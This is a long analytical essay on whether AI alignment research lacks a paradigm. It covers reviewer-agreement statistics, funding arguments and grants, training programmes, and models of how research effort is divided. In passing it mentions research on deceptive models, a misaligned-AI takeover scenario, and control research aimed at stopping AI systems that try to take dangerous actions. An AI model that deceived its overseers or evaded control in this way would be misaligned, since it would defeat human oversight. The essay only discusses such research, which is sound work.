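Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts the same set of questions. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, published the results as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). The interviewer found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might think.

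Six experts chose mechanistic interpretability when asked which research would reduce the risk most, and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model only through its behaviour, and four favoured governance research. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two rejected it. Nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments.

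These counts do not show how common each view is in the field. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so experts who did not mention a view may well have held it. The interviewer also picked people partly for their diversity of opinion, which exaggerates the disagreement, but could not interview anyone from MIRI, which hides some of it.

Two of the answers are more revealing than the totals. Evan Hubinger wanted interpretability because nobody can tell how a change in training affects the chance of producing a deceptive model, so ruling out deception requires looking inside. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box tests could provide "up to 85% of what we need", and that interpretability lacked a good definition and might not be ready in time. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how fast interpretability will advance, and partly about how much assurance is enough. Because of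 the second disagreement, they could draw different conclusions from the same successful test, and Kuhn described this kind of debate over standards. Both answers are about three years old, long enough in this field that they are best read as a record of what the two thought then.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement much more precisely. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, and needed human judgements to score the models against. (The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60% of the time.)

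Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four first worked alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with that of the other pair. The researcher had not talked to that pair, so the measured agreement can't come from one researcher persuading another.

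Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that a researcher made after discussion and with "strong" confidence, where it reached 68% on just 65 comparisons.

The published benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. Often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score for each proposal from researchers other than the first one and their discussion partner, and noted which was higher. This gave the estimate of 77%. A stricter method, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only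 50 of the 92.

The 77% describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody found them clear. As a measure of how far safety researchers agree about proposals in general, the 53% is the fairer figure, but it too has a flaw. According to a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, reading and discussion together came to about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Transcripts of the discussions support the critic to some extent:

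| Why two researchers disagreed | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
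| Other | 19% |

Only the second row is clearly a disagreement about standards. Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and ignorance of earlier work together account for 37%, and any field would have some of these.

### How well physicists agree

The 53% would be good evidence of a missing paradigm if reviewers in mature fields did much better on the same task. They do when the task is judging finished papers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) covers a large machine-learning conference (since renamed NeurIPS) at which 3,242 reviewers judged 2,425 papers. When two of them had reviewed the same two papers, they agreed about which was better in 70 to 75% of cases, according to *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023).

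But papers report results, which proposals lack. The closest comparison is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which experts in natural language processing reviewed ideas that nobody had carried out. Half of the reviewers picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with that division 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR, another large conference, in 2024. Most of the gap between alignment researchers and conference reviewers could therefore come from judging plans instead of results.

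In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues had two committees review the same tenth of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021. The committees made the same decision on 77% of the papers. This matches the benchmark's figure, but the two are less comparable than they look, because committees that reject most papers will agree on many rejections by chance. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) puts chance agreement at the 2014 conference at about 64%, and 77% is much less impressive against that baseline than against 50%.

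In a 1981 study of older fields, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 50 each in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics, to a fresh set of reviewers. About a quarter of the funding decisions would have come out the other way. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to attributing these "reversals" to luck. The officials who made the original decisions had also read the reviewers' comments, and the number of reversals gave no information beyond the correlations between the two sets of average ratings, which were 0.60 in chemistry, 0.62 in physics and 0.66 in economics.

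These correlations allow a rough comparison with the safety proposals. If average ratings from groups of k reviewers correlate at R, ratings from single reviewers correlate at about r = R/(k − (k − 1)R). With R = 0.62 and about four reviewers per proposal, r is 0.29. If ratings follow a bell curve, the probability that two reviewers rank a random pair of proposals in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 59%.

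| What people judged | Agreement (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| AI safety proposals, first opinions (Baig and colleagues) | 53% |
| Ideas in language processing (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) | 56% |
| Solid-state physics proposals, estimated from the correlation in Harnad | about 59% |
| Machine-learning papers, 2016 (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*) | 70–75% |

The safety researchers still come last, but only slightly behind physics, and their task was probably harder. One AI model wrote all the proposals they assessed, and a filter removed the weaker ones, so the proposals likely differed less in quality than real grant applications do.

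Kuhn set the social sciences apart from physics, yet in the 1981 study the reviewers in economics agreed with each other slightly more than those in physics. Garfield (1993), in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4*, calls this one of the study's most surprising results. Stephen Cole concluded, in a commentary on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), that consensus is low at the research frontier of every science. Since the level of agreement among reviewers does not distinguish physics from economics, it cannot show that alignment lacks a paradigm.

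If Cole is right, what researchers no longer argue about is better evidence of a paradigm than their opinions about new proposals. Two physicists may disagree over a grant application and still teach their students the same mechanics. One commenter on Soares's post wondered what an elementary textbook by all the major alignment researchers would contain, and answering that would be a better test of whether the field has a paradigm.

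### Other explanations for the same disagreement

If alignment researchers do disagree unusually often, the cause may be something other than a missing paradigm, such as the field's youth. A commenter on Soares's post estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to reach normal science, and that alignment was then 10 to 15 years old. The two explanations are hard to separate, since Kuhn expected young fields to lack a paradigm, but they imply different patterns of agreement over time. If youth is the cause, agreement should rise gradually as researchers gain experience and more of them are taught the same material, and senior researchers should already agree more than beginners. On Kuhn's account, agreement should rise quickly after a particular achievement, as researchers leave rival schools to build on it. Repeating the exercise with the 135 proposals every few years would help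 show which is happening.

Alignment may also be closer to engineering than to science. Engineers often favour different designs without disputing any theory, and they choose between them by building and testing. Angelou, in *There is no royal road to alignment*, and Richard Ngo, in the FAR AI interviews, both class safety as science. For Ngo, engineering means making systems as powerful as possible without necessarily understanding them, and science means understanding them well enough to predict the next one. These definitions do not establish how alignment researchers actually work, but their reaction to a system that passed a demanding safety test could. The result should end the argument between supporters of different methods if the field is engineering, whereas if it lacks shared standards, they will go on to argue about whether the test meant anything. The exchange between Hubinger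 and Cotra suggests that at least some of them would keep arguing.

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that the thing under study did not exist until recently. Angelou said in 2022 that researchers could not observe the technology they were all working on. Hubinger defended MIRI's early theory on the same ground, because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and said that experiments had looked much less attractive only three or four years before the interview. People with nothing to observe will disagree more, however good their concepts are. If this explanation is right, researchers should converge on questions that experiments on current models can answer and stay divided about superintelligence. The largest category of disagreement in the transcripts, different expectations about facts, fits this well, since it includes guesses about how future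 AIs will behave. If the field were instead missing a concept, researchers who had seen all the same experiments would still describe the results in incompatible terms.

Finally, the field draws on philosophy, mathematics, computer science and increasingly the social sciences, and researchers bring the standards of their old fields with them. Gillian Hadfield complained in the FAR AI interviews that researchers with technical training treat human values as a fixed list, when a social scientist would see them as a product of how people interact. These different standards probably explain some of the distance between safety and ethics. They can't explain the 53%, because all ten of those researchers did empirical work on AI safety and came from two organisations.

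For the same reason, the 53% does not measure disagreement between schools. In Kuhn's later account, members of a school share examples and values, so they should agree with each other far more than with outsiders. None of these studies compared agreement within schools to agreement between them. Someone could do so by giving the same proposals to, say, ten agent-foundations researchers and ten interpretability researchers, with enough time to read them, and recording where each was trained. High agreement within each group and chance agreement between them would be strong evidence of rival schools, if the split followed the researchers' agendas and not their degrees. If agreement were equally low within and between the groups, it would be more likely that new proposals are hard for anyone to judge.

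## The case for funding conceptual and independent research

Funders of alignment research have to choose between proposals that even the field's own researchers rank hardly better than chance on first reading. One answer is to pay capable people to develop their own approaches. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) makes this case in a guide for people considering such work. Wentworth uses "independent" to mean both self-employed and without a standard agenda to follow. He lived on research grants himself and expected to make about $90,000 that year.

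His argument comes in a section headed "Preparadigmicity". With the second step, which he leaves implicit, it goes like this:

1. Researchers don't yet have the right way of framing the alignment problem, so finding one is a central part of the job.
2. Institutions train people in an existing framing and judge their work by its standards. No framing of alignment commands general agreement, so no institution can train or judge alignment researchers by a settled standard.
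3. The field therefore needs people who are not committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organisations.
4. Funders should pay such people directly.

Wentworth supports the first step by saying that researchers are fundamentally confused about agency (roughly, what it means for something to pursue goals), and that alignment is largely a future problem involving technology nobody has invented. The point about technology has weakened since 2021 because researchers can now study capable AI agents, though it still holds for systems far more capable than people. The third step is plausible but incomplete. Someone free of existing agendas still has to find a good framing, and most early researchers of electricity who developed their own theories got them wrong.

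The argument also does not favour conceptual research, which tries to clarify a problem by argument or mathematics without experiments on AI models. A person with a new framing may well want to test it on real systems. The case for conceptual work depends on the further claims that the field's concepts are confused and that thinking will fix them faster than experiments will.

The second step also creates a problem for the fourth, because if no institution can judge this research by a settled standard, a grant fund can't either. Much of Wentworth's practical advice is about how to get funded despite this.

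### Explaining an approach that nobody shares

Wentworth illustrates research without a paradigm by quoting Kuhn on the early optical writers, who had to address rival schools as well as nature. In a settled field, a paper can get to its result quickly because readers already know why the problem matters and trust the tools. An alignment researcher's readers may not accept the problem's importance or the tools, so the researcher has to persuade them first. Wentworth thinks this explaining is how ideas spread and eventually create a paradigm. In the meantime, it gets researchers paid and brings them useful comments.

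He advises researchers to write down why they chose their problems, why their tools look promising, what results they expect and what success would look like. Much of this will rest on intuition, and he advises them to describe how they actually came to an idea without formalising or researching every claim. He also asks theorists to sketch experiments that could test their ideas, and experimenters to sketch the theory behind theirs. He wants posts to open with examples before the abstract explanation, because even readers with technical training often skip dense mathematics.

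According to Wentworth, the most common mistake newcomers make is having no view of the main obstacles to alignment. His remedy comes from Richard Hamming, who asked chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. Wentworth similarly asks would-be alignment researchers what the field's most important problems are and how they will solve them. He guesses that a large majority of people with clear answers get funded.

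When Hamming asked chemists what the important problems in their field were, they could compare their answers with what other chemists thought. Alignment researchers have no agreed list of important problems, so a clear answer shows only that an applicant has a model of the alignment problem, which may be wrong, and has connected a plan to it.

Wentworth also recommends reading enough to know which strategies have already failed, and drawing on knowledge that others in the field lack. He has used systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory himself. He quotes Adam Shimi's warning that most people who look for a direction "no one else has tried" pick the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried.

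Wentworth directs readers who need money to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Its application took him about a day, and decisions usually came within a month. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had told him that successful applicants usually had written an application that showed a real understanding of the problem (which was rare), had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had published something online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expects most newcomers to need the online writing.

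A commenter under the guide warned that the forums can look open to every new idea, but they are also where researchers who prefer particular problems and styles of work meet each other. If so, newcomers with a very unfamiliar framing are the least likely to attract attention there, although according to the argument, the field needs them most.

### Paying for work that is probably wrong

Another commenter, with about three years of savings, asked how to find out quickly whether they were suited to alignment research. Wentworth replied that people already disagreed about the quality of the field's research, and so about who was suited to it. He described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications. The two had very different views of what mattered most in alignment and expected to rank applications differently, but they thought they would mostly agree on which ones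 deserved any money.

Wentworth explained that there was enough money to fund projects based on views he thought were probably wrong. If Hubinger valued a project highly and Wentworth found Hubinger's model of the problem plausible, the project merited a grant. Wentworth expected Hubinger to do the same for the projects Wentworth favoured. An evaluator would reject an application mainly when they could find no plausible model that made it valuable.

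Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 10% chance of being right. A project based on the model will be worth thirty times its cost if the model is right and nothing otherwise. The expected value is 0.1 × 30, or three times the cost, so the evaluator should fund the project even though it will probably be worth nothing.

Evaluators who follow the rule therefore accept a great deal of waste. If ten projects rest on ten models that contradict each other, at least nine start from a false model. Evaluators accept this because it would be worse to let their own mistaken model lead them to reject the one project that would have worked.

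Other errors are harder to defend. As Wentworth states it, the rule includes the benefit of a project if its model is right but leaves out the harm it would do if the model is wrong. Suppose the project above would do harm worth five times its cost if its model were false, perhaps by making AI systems more capable without making them safer. The expected value is then 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5, or −1.5 times the cost. The rule also favours people who can explain themselves, which Faraday, with his hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, might have struggled to do in an application.

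When money is short, evaluators have to rank projects, and they can't use the rule to do it. Baig and colleagues later measured how well safety researchers agree about rankings, but nobody seems to have tested whether they agree about a cutoff. Such a test would have to account for chance agreement, because two evaluators who each rejected 80% of applications at random would still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²).

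### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published signed reasons for many of their grants, so readers can check how far they followed such a rule. In November 2020 the fund announced ten grants worth up to $355,000 and a separate one of up to $150,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) reports $1,650,795 for 27 grantees, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports a further $982,469 for 18. Some of this money went to projects unrelated to alignment, such as a pandemic app. The following grants supported conceptual work or people with their own research agendas.

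| Grantee and round | Amount | Work | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy, 2020 | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment | Strong references from other researchers |
| Richard Ngo, 2020 | Up to $150,000 | A PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and advanced AI | The field's foundations need clarifying; earlier writing |
| John Wentworth, May 2021 | $35,000 | Testing whether AI systems form the same abstractions as people | Exciting project; good past work |
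| Adam Shimi, May 2021 | $60,000 | Defining what it means for a system to have goals | Imprecise language causes confusion; research experience |
| Alexander Turner, May 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising how an AI can avoid side effects | Good past work; references |
| Logan Strohl, May 2021 | $80,000 | A method for investigating ill-defined questions | Researchers struggle to make progress on such questions |
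| Joe Collman, July 2021 | $35,000 | Ways of using AI to help people supervise AI | Useful insights; potential of a risky project |

Kosoy's grant comes closest to Wentworth's rule. Habryka, who evaluated it, did not fully understand her agenda, so he relied on researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all thought the agenda was "an angle worth pursuing", though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

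Habryka had also backed Turner twice before, despite serious doubts. In 2019 he thought that work on side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. Without endorsements from people he trusted, he probably would not have recommended the first grant, for fear of drawing attention away from better approaches. By 2020 Turner's work had made him more open to the approach. He also argued that it is generally better to fund a promising approach that many people doubt than one already known to be good, because others are much more likely to take up the good one anyway. Habryka also considered the harm a project might do if its model was wrong, which the rule as Wentworth stated it did not include.

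Hubinger, a guest manager in the May 2021 round, found Wentworth's project exciting but would have supported him even without that. He wanted to give researchers with a good record "a sort of tenure", so that they could work on ideas that excited only them. Universities grant tenure after specialists have judged a person's work, and Hubinger also had specialists to consult, citing two MIRI researchers' high opinion of Wentworth. He could judge Wentworth by the standards of agent foundations, even though the wider field shared no standard. The second step of the argument is therefore too strong, because a school of thought can judge its own members without a paradigm for the whole field.

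The managers were less enthusiastic about independence than Wentworth was. Adam Gleave set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because few people are productive in isolation. He made an exception for Shimi, who had a PhD, met Hubinger for about an hour a week and wanted a job at an organisation later. Another manager, Daniel Eth, supported $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin's independent work on AI forecasting, but warned that such researchers can lose touch with a field's concerns, get little feedback and fail to find readers. The two largest grants in that round went to universities. They provided $250,000 for a PhD student and up to $200,000 for a new laboratory at Cambridge, a total of up to $450,000, compared with $205,000 for Wentworth, Shimi, Turner and Strohl combined.

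Strohl's grant is the only one in the table whose description uses the word "pre-paradigmatic". Habryka wrote that Strohl wanted to help researchers in "AI alignment and related pre-paradigmatic fields" make progress on confusing questions. Strohl's method involved long, patient observation in areas where existing concepts mislead people. Habryka thought the project would probably produce little of value, but might help many future researchers in a way that few other projects could. He thought better ways of thinking would help the field more than extra people would, because newcomers were struggling to find anywhere to contribute and most people in the field had trouble using each other's results.

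In other cases the managers used the idea without the word "preparadigmatic", or used neither. Ngo's application said that the field's foundations were "still in flux". As evidence, he noted that many researchers considered inner alignment (getting a trained system's own goals to match the ones it was trained on) the hardest problem, although until very recently they had no term for it. Gleave hoped that Shimi's work would expose hidden assumptions, but doubted that anyone would find a universally accepted definition of goals. The reasons for Turner's and Collman's grants concern the person and the project, and the description of the field was at most background to these decisions.

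Collman's grant also raised the question of when to stop funding a researcher. It was his third, and Gleave would normally have expected a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. But Collman had chosen risky problems, which may yield no results for a long time, so Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt and planned to put more weight on concrete output next time. Critics complain that conceptual research escapes evaluation in this way.

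The fund also turned down people who later did well. Steve Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, while working in industry, and blogged about his ideas for about a year before applying. LTFF rejected him but advised him on what was missing. Someone passed his application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. By 2022 Shimi was naming Byrnes among the researchers he wanted more of in the field. One case is little evidence of how often the fund was wrong, but it suggests that applicants benefit from having more than one funder.

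### Trying to produce independent thinkers

LTFF then funded an attempt to train such people. Shimi's programme Refine ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out the reasoning. Shimi thought no current approach looked like a full solution, so he wanted more people to attack the problem in more varied ways. Other training programmes relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their knowledge. But people who started alone got hardly any feedback. Shimi therefore acted as a generalist mentor who would criticise any idea without steering participants towards an agenda of his own.

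The five participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on different views of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed their assumptions and limits with Shimi, wrote them up, and either developed them or moved on.

Shimi had wanted to create researchers with "radically different agendas". In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, he judged that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ radically from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. The participants had posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

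He first blamed how participants were selected. Refine had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so it was not going to attract linguists or sociologists. He also thought participants should have begun with a broad survey of existing work and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment.

A later commenter thought the score was harsh, because even a perfectly run programme would rarely produce a new direction and three months was too short. The arithmetic supports this, since even if each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically different agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The result is evidence against a 50% success rate, at which all five would fail only about 3% of the time, but it can't distinguish a 10% rate from zero.

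Shimi also ended Refine because he had come to suspect that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be right for a problem with plenty of time, but he had a plan for working on the question himself. Refine's result fits Wentworth's premise that nobody knows how to train such researchers, and it supports funding people who already have their own approach more than it supports funding programmes meant to produce them.

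The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar for thirty people in 2026, tried again with a similar diagnosis. They call the field pre-paradigmatic and argue that funders and training programmes want readable results within months. They say people in an unsettled field can reliably produce such results only by accepting a framing too early and doing normal science inside it. They told participants to look for foundations and ignore output. At first the participants did not believe them and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

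AFFINE's organisers also have an argument that Wentworth didn't have in 2021. AI models are getting very good at well-specified problems with answers that a machine can check, so the organisers expect useful progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions. Baig and colleagues found that models are poor at judging safety proposals, which gives this some support. However, no one has shown that a month at a seminar makes people better at finding questions. Participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, but the organisers admit that they can't measure the free thinking they wanted to encourage.

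### The case for an ordinary research field

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same description when they proposed an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety. Machine learning was advancing very fast. A leading network had trained on two graphics processors ten years earlier, and by 2022 the largest models used thousands. Safety research had not kept pace, and they thought it would need many more people. They argued that older, mathematical approaches could not absorb many researchers because the work was still "pre-paradigmatic" and it was unclear which concrete directions to pursue. Safety work on deep learning was easier to expand, but it often made AI systems more capable as a side effect.

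They proposed copying the habits that had made machine learning good at solving technical problems. Researchers would break a distant goal into small, measurable problems that many teams could work on, such as making models honest or detecting unusual inputs. Anonymous reviewers would have to find the work valuable, and researchers would have to show by measurement that a safety method did not improve a system's general abilities.

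This is a good argument about how to expand the field, but a weaker one against funding conceptual research at all. If a kind of research can use only fifty people, it may still be worth paying those fifty. Hendrycks and his co-author seem to accept this, since they meant their approach to stand alongside the others. Habryka had also noticed that newcomers struggled to contribute, but he took it as a reason to invest in better ways of thinking. The two sides disagree mainly about whether solving the small problems would add up to solving the large one. Burfoot's account of planning research shows how this can fail. Researchers there agreed on test problems and scores for decades but, in his view, made little progress.

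A commenter under Wentworth's guide made a related case for staying in academia or industry. The commenter expected the objection that academic journals had no place for preparadigmatic work, and answered that researchers should aim to make the field paradigmatic and solve concrete technical problems instead of spending too long on research agendas. The commenter knew of respected researchers in another field who stayed out of AI safety because they could not measure progress or tell what was likely to work, and argued that safety could attract "tons of academics" if it became an ordinary academic field with measurable quality. The commenter added that a good supervisor makes research much faster, even one who works on something else.

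This reply is in some ways closer to Kuhn than the guide is. Kuhn thought a field unites around an achievement that people from several schools recognise, and solving a concrete problem might produce one. Wentworth expects explanation to contribute more to creating a paradigm, but Kuhn's optical writers had explained themselves to rival schools for a long time without agreeing. Still, nobody can create a paradigm by deciding to measure quality, because a solution that scores well in one school will not persuade schools that do not share its problem.

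### Who pays in 2026

LTFF announced in August 2026 that it would close. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it was closing because its managers had other work they thought mattered more and many other funders had entered the field.

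Supporting independent researchers also burdened the funder. Grants to individuals were among the unusual grants that had most excited Parikh, but they took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. A university takes on much of this burden when it employs a researcher. Over time, Parikh found himself considering only grants that the charity could easily handle.

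Parikh did not want to give the fund's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Donors' advisers seem to agree. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation can't use its evaluation of LTFF to decide whether to rely on the successor, which has a new team and a different scope. This is some evidence for the second step of Wentworth's argument, since LTFF had no settled standard that a new team could take over.

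About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, will go to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. LTFF's managers will direct the other roughly $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion, so funders can back different schools of thought without first agreeing on what good research is.

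EA Funds justifies the new fund without mentioning paradigms. It expects a large wave of donations from people made rich by AI, and cites an estimate that they could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. It thinks the field has too few organisations to use such money well, and that new ones need small, early grants, typically of less than $150,000, though individuals can still apply. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to be extremely successful. It also wants open applications because they bring in projects nobody would have thought to request. Wentworth could accept all of this, but his reason for funding individuals was that the field lacked ideas, whereas EA Funds mainly wants more organisations.

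The two funds also differ on who should choose grants. EA Funds has hired a full-time manager, partly to answer applicants faster. Parikh argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep enough views to back promising ideas with low status, and LTFF had preferred managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. For conventional projects, a faster answer is probably worth more than deeper views. But Parikh's worry seems justified for work like Kosoy's agenda, which was so hard to assess that even Habryka had to rely on other researchers.

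The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds alignment research through a programme called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the programme's first awards in February 2026 and put total support at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of that went to these 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, roughly ten or more times the typical LTFF grant. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and invited 101 full proposals. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how far others could act on the results, and the team's ability.

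The Alignment Project's application process was much longer than LTFF's. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. AISI also chose the research questions. *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Applicants could propose their own methods, but they did not have to justify the questions.

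AISI says it funds such a wide range of projects because alignment needs ideas and tools from many disciplines. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI. They plan to study, for example, how designers could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Much of this research is conceptual, but it will be done by professors whose field has a settled way of checking proofs. Economists can therefore tell whether the mathematics is right, though not necessarily whether it bears on alignment. AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to run further academic grant programmes.

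## Many research agendas or a few

A fund that pays people to follow their own ideas will end up supporting many approaches to alignment. People often defend this variety by pointing out that the field has no paradigm, so nobody knows which research agenda is right and the field should not commit to one. The lack of a paradigm doesn't justify variety by itself, because spreading researchers over several agendas helps only if it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, and it can lower that chance if every agenda has too few people. Philosophers of science have studied this trade-off with mathematical models since at least 1990.

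### Shimi's case against a single paradigm

Adam Shimi's 2021 post, which mentioned that several people privately wanted to make alignment paradigmatic, argued against doing so in the obvious ways. Shimi stated the problem as "Make AIs well-behaved" and left both halves vague on purpose. "AIs" stands for whatever systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for what people actually want those systems to do. Research on the problem then takes three forms:

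1. Defining, which means saying more exactly what "AIs" or "well-behaved" refers to. Forecasts of how advanced AI will arrive belong here.
2. Exploring, which means working out what a definition implies. This takes real effort because nobody sees all the consequences of a definition at once.
3. Solving, which means finding a method that works under a given pair of definitions, or proving that there isn't one.

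One piece of work can do more than one of these. The logical induction paper defined part of what it means for an agent to reason well and solved that part with an algorithm. Shimi thought large proposals, such as Paul Christiano's or MIRI's, become easier to compare once readers separate them in this way. Two researchers who seem to disagree about a solution may be assuming different kinds of AI.

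Shimi described two ways a single paradigm could mislead the field. One is for researchers to build it around an abstraction such as agency, hoping that alignment will look easy once they understand agency completely. Shimi agreed that such work was valuable but thought it might arrive too late, because the first paradigm of a science usually can't handle the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and getting from one to the next takes decades at best.

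The other way is to fix the definitions of "AIs" and "well-behaved" now and require everyone to use them. Researchers could then measure their progress, but they might be progressing towards the wrong goal. For example, if the field had defined "AIs" in 2018 as agents trained from scratch on games, it would have had to start again when language models became the dominant kind of AI.

The worry about definitions is a good reason not to settle them early. The worry about time is a reason not to rely entirely on slow agendas, but it isn't a reason to have many, since ten slow agendas would also be late and one fast agenda might not be.

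A commenter pointed out that the scheme is itself an attempt to establish a paradigm, and Shimi largely accepted this. The commenter suggested arguing more simply that it was too early to choose a paradigm and that people should let one emerge. Shimi thought this left out half the point, which was that even a mature alignment field would need separate paradigms for the systems and for the desired behaviour, because it exists to solve a problem rather than to explain a phenomenon.

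In Kuhn's terms the scheme is less than a paradigm, because researchers can use it to classify a result but it contains no exemplar of a good result. The commenter objected on more practical grounds that people were already careful not to treat any agenda as the only one, so it was unclear what anyone should do differently.

### Agreeing on what success would prove

The 2022 EA Forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* expresses doubt that a paradigm will arrive by itself. It calls for researchers to build consensus on foundations deliberately, partly because they may get only one chance to align a system that matches people across many domains.

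The post calls for a consensus narrower than a paradigm. Researchers need not agree on which agenda is most promising, but they should try to agree on conditional claims, such as that an agenda, if it succeeds, will have contributed meaningfully to aligning a system as capable as people. The post suggests that researchers publish their assumptions, hold conferences to examine them, and set up teams to attack them. Its example of a successful attack is Stuart Armstrong's argument that one can assign people any values, which undermined a plan to have machines work out human values. The post also calls for more agendas, so its objection is to leaving disagreements unaddressed, not to variety.

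Its author admits that the effort could backfire if everyone deferred to a few critics and dropped a good agenda. One commenter thought the main question was whether evidence from weaker AI systems carries over to stronger ones. If it does, researchers can use experiments to choose between agendas, and the commenter expected it to carry over better as AI approached human level. Another pointed out that ranking agendas matters little when donors can afford to fund nearly all of them. The author answered that a shortage of talented people was at least partly limiting the field, so even with plenty of money, each person working on a hopeless agenda was someone who could have been working on a better one.

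### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) presents a classic model in the philosophy of science of how a limited workforce is divided. It describes a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so the community never finds it, even though each chemist chose sensibly.

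Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway, and Kitcher thought this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on it. On this view, a researcher can think an agenda is probably wrong and still help the field most by working on it, if few others do.

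In the model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it. The chance is zero with nobody, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling p, the chance of success with unlimited effort. One formula with this shape is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people and k measures how quickly the method responds to more of them. Suppose N people can choose between two methods, the ceiling of the better one is p₁ and that of the other is p₂, and at most one method can work. The best number to put on the better method is then

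n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

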